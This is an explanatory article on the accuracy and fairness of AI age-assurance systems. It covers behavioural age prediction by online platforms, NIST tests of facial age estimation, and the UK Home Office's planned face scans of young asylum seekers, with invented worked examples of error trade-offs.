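One tenth of the adults and one tenth of the minors belong to a group whose behaviour the model associates with younger users, so their scores are half a point higher on average. All these figures are invented.

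| | Group that looks younger | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 6,000 (6.7%) | 18,400 (2.3%) |
| Minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Minors missed | 670 (6.7%) | 14,300 (15.9%) |
| Share of restricted users who are minors | 61% | 80% |

The service wrongly restricts about 24,400 adults. The group makes up a tenth of all adults but a quarter of those restricted. Its minors are better protected, because the model misses a smaller share of them. Whether the group appears to be at a disadvantage therefore depends on whether error rates are compared among adults or among minors.

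Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would reduce the number of missed minors from about 14,900 to 2,100 but raise the number of restricted adults to about 156,000. It would restrict 31% of adults in the group and 16% of other adults. The ratio between the two rates would fall from 2.9 to 1.9, but the gap would grow from 4 percentage points to 15.

The threshold implies a judgement about how bad each error is. A service that wants to minimise total harm should restrict a user when

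p × harm of missing a minor > (1 − p) × harm of restricting an adult

where p is the probability that the user is a minor. Outside the group, someone with a score of 2 has a 33% probability of being a minor, so that threshold makes sense if missing a minor is twice as harmful as restricting an adult. At a score of 1 the probability is 2.4%, which would justify a restriction only if missing a minor were 40 times as harmful.

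Within the group, someone with a score of 2 has only a 10% probability of being a minor. Raising the group's threshold to 2.5 would make its error rates equal to everyone else's, but the service would need to know who belongs to the group.

Age predictions may be less certain for parents who play children's games with their children. Roblox acknowledges that parents and children may enjoy the same games and that language varies with culture and community as well as age. If a model uses a long account history or a payment card as evidence of adulthood, its predictions may also be less certain for adults who have recently come online or have no card.

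### What the companies have published

None of the company pages described here gives error rates by gender, ethnicity or income. Meta wrote in 2022 that before using its classifier in a new country, it checks accuracy for different groups, including people who joined recently and have interacted with little content, but it gave no results. eWeek made a similar complaint about the newer system in its headline, *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*.

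Discord claims its model is as accurate as biometric methods but gives no figure. It also expects that more than 90% of users will never have to confirm their age. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because most users never try to open age-restricted content, so they would have no reason to prove their age even if the model had estimated it incorrectly.

Roblox reports that when its model is highly confident, it agrees with trained reviewers more than 80% of the time on accounts the reviewers consider adult. More than 99% of its high-confidence estimates stay in the same age band from one day to the next, though a consistent estimate can still be wrong. The model's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks users, is above 0.9. None of these figures shows how many adults the system would restrict at a given threshold.

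Roblox also reports that its most reliable age labels come from users who completed a strong age check, and that these users differ from the rest. This problem affects any such evaluation. Roblox's engineers therefore give more weight to underrepresented groups. If 40% of frequent players and 10% of occasional players completed the check, each labelled frequent player would count 2.5 times and each labelled occasional player 10 times. This weighting makes the sample representative only if the occasional players who completed the check behave like those who didn't.

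Before training, Roblox also removes labelled examples that seem out of place or mislabelled. This can remove real errors, such as an account that a child uses after an adult passed the age check. But an adult who behaves like a typical child may look mislabelled too, and removing many such adults would make the model underestimate how common they are.

### Who can appeal

An adult who can easily prove their age may lose only a few minutes to a wrong prediction. Meta acknowledges that many people, especially young people, lack government identification, and that some face financial or social obstacles to getting it. In *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*, Kroeber-Riel (2025) makes the same point for Google while arguing against compulsory identity checks for everyone.

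An identity document may not be enough to verify a user's age. Persona, which handles ChatGPT's age checks, compares the photograph on the document with a new selfie. This could cause difficulty for people whose appearance has changed, including some transgender people. Others may have a valid document but good reason not to upload it. Discord accepts that privacy and identity are matters of safety for some communities.

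Differences at each stage multiply. In the example above, suppose that 20% of the restricted adults in the group have no identity document and that the face scan fails for 30%, compared with 5% and 10% of the other restricted adults. If these problems are independent, about 360 adults in the group and 90 others can't use either method. That is 1 in 250 of the group's adults and 1 in 8,800 of the rest. The difference is 35-fold, although the model's error rates differed only threefold.

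Discord and Google may treat a payment card as a sign that a user is an adult, and in many places they also accept one as proof. An adult without a card may therefore be more likely to be misclassified as a minor and have fewer ways to appeal.

This also makes appeals a poor measure of fairness. If half of the wrongly restricted adults outside the group appealed successfully but only a quarter of those inside it did, the group would account for 14% of successful appeals, even though it makes up 25% of wrongly restricted adults.

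Children whom a model mistakes for adults have less reason to complain than adults it mistakes for children. A minor can ask ChatGPT to restore its protections for minors by verifying their age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says parents can't do this for them, so a parent who notices the mistake has to persuade the child to correct it.

### Public tests of facial age estimation

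Facial age estimation resembles behavioural prediction in that a neural network converts an image into learned numbers and then estimates an age from them. Outsiders can test it much more easily than behavioural prediction because they need only photographs of people whose ages they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first round of the current programme, which covered six algorithms.

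*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) summarises NIST's results. NIST uses about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police records. On the photographs from its 2014 test, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.27 years to 3.08 by 2024. For people aged 18 to 24, average errors in the first round ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the type of photograph.

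With errors of that size, a face scan can't reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so services often set a "challenge age" of 25 and ask anyone who looks younger for further proof. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, concludes that such systems must reject everyone who isn't clearly above the age limit. Many young adults will therefore fail the scan even if it works as intended.

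Raising the challenge age reduces one type of error but increases the other. For one company's algorithm, raising it from 25 to 31 reduced the share of minors who passed from 2.9% to 0.3%, but increased the share of adults wrongly sent for another check from 8.2% to 19.9%.

In the first round, NIST also found large differences between groups. Errors were almost always higher for women than for men, and the largest published difference was by birthplace. One algorithm judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be at least 25, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa. A platform using that algorithm with a challenge age of 25 would have let most of the West African teenagers through as adults.

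Errors also depend on how close someone is to the age threshold. One algorithm mistook 20-year-olds for people of 25 or older about 15 times as often as it did 14-year-olds. The British regulator Ofcom has warned that few methods can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, and that face scans are less accurate at younger ages.

Newer algorithms have smaller differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the results of 15 May 2026, the best algorithm let through 1.7% of minors at a challenge age of 25, with a margin of one percentage point. The developer Innovatrics reduced its average error for men and women born in East Africa to less than 3.5 years. The identity company Entrust's algorithm wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. These rates were among the lowest so far,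 but men would still need a second check about twice as often as women.

These averages don't show that one algorithm is best for everyone. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the rankings change with demographics, image resolution and the chosen threshold. An algorithm's estimates for the same person can also vary from day to day. NIST tested the original six algorithms on one man's daily self-portraits, and the estimates from even the most consistent algorithm had a standard deviation of more than two years.

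Suppose a 17-year-old's age estimates average 22 with a standard deviation of 2. A single scan would put them above 25 about 7% of the time, but if the errors were independent, they would have a 29% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A platform that allows repeated scans may therefore miss far more minors than expected from a test with one photograph per person.

### Age estimates for asylum seekers

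A teenager who passes for an adult on Discord gains access to more content. If officials mistake a child seeking asylum for an adult, the child can end up in adult accommodation or detention.

The UK Home Office plans to use facial age estimation on people who arrive and claim to be children. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) reports that the department published a guide in May 2026, scheduled tests for the rest of the year and intends to start using it at the border in 2027. The government presents the software as support for officers' initial decisions. Under current policy, officers treat someone who claims to be a child as one unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. The UK Supreme Court upheld this policy in 2021, reasoning that people should challenge individual errors instead of the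 whole policy.

The initial decision is difficult to challenge. It cannot be appealed, so a young person has to seek judicial review. Someone treated as an adult also loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at their asylum interview.

Officers already make many mistakes without software. Three charities found that officers had wrongly treated more than 1,300 children as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. An official inspection of 100 initial decisions found 29 people who were treated as adults and later assessed by local authorities, which concluded that 22 were children. The disputed cases that reach local authorities are probably the most doubtful, so officers are not necessarily wrong about three quarters of all the people they consider adults.

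These errors could be an argument for a more consistent tool, but the available results for the software are poor. The investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports analysed a leaked Home Office evaluation and found that the system classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when it used the lower-quality images typical at borders. NIST notes that its own border photographs often have poor lighting and awkward head positions. Birthplace may also affect accuracy. The algorithm that judged 84% of the 17-year-old West Africans to be at least 25 would classify most of them as adults even with a cut-off seven years above the age of majority. The Home Office may choose a better algorithm, but these results show why it needs to test the software on the groups it will assess and with the cameras it will use.

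Human Rights Watch and a British coalition of refugee and children's organisations oppose the plan, mainly over concerns about accuracy and bias. Jha adds that even a more accurate scan would be objectionable because it would come before anyone considers the asylum claim, before a social worker is involved and usually before the young person has a lawyer. Jha also argues that describing the software as assistive keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI.

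Whether an assistive tool protects children depends on how officers combine its estimate with their own judgement. Suppose officers mistake 10% of 16-year-olds for adults, the software mistakes 67% of them for adults, and the two sets of errors are independent. If the Home Office treated someone as an adult only when both agreed, it would misclassify about 7% of these children. If it treated someone as an adult when either the officers or the software judged them to be one, it would misclassify about 70%. Requiring agreement would help less if officers and software tended to overestimate the ages of the same children, for example those who look exhausted after a long journey.
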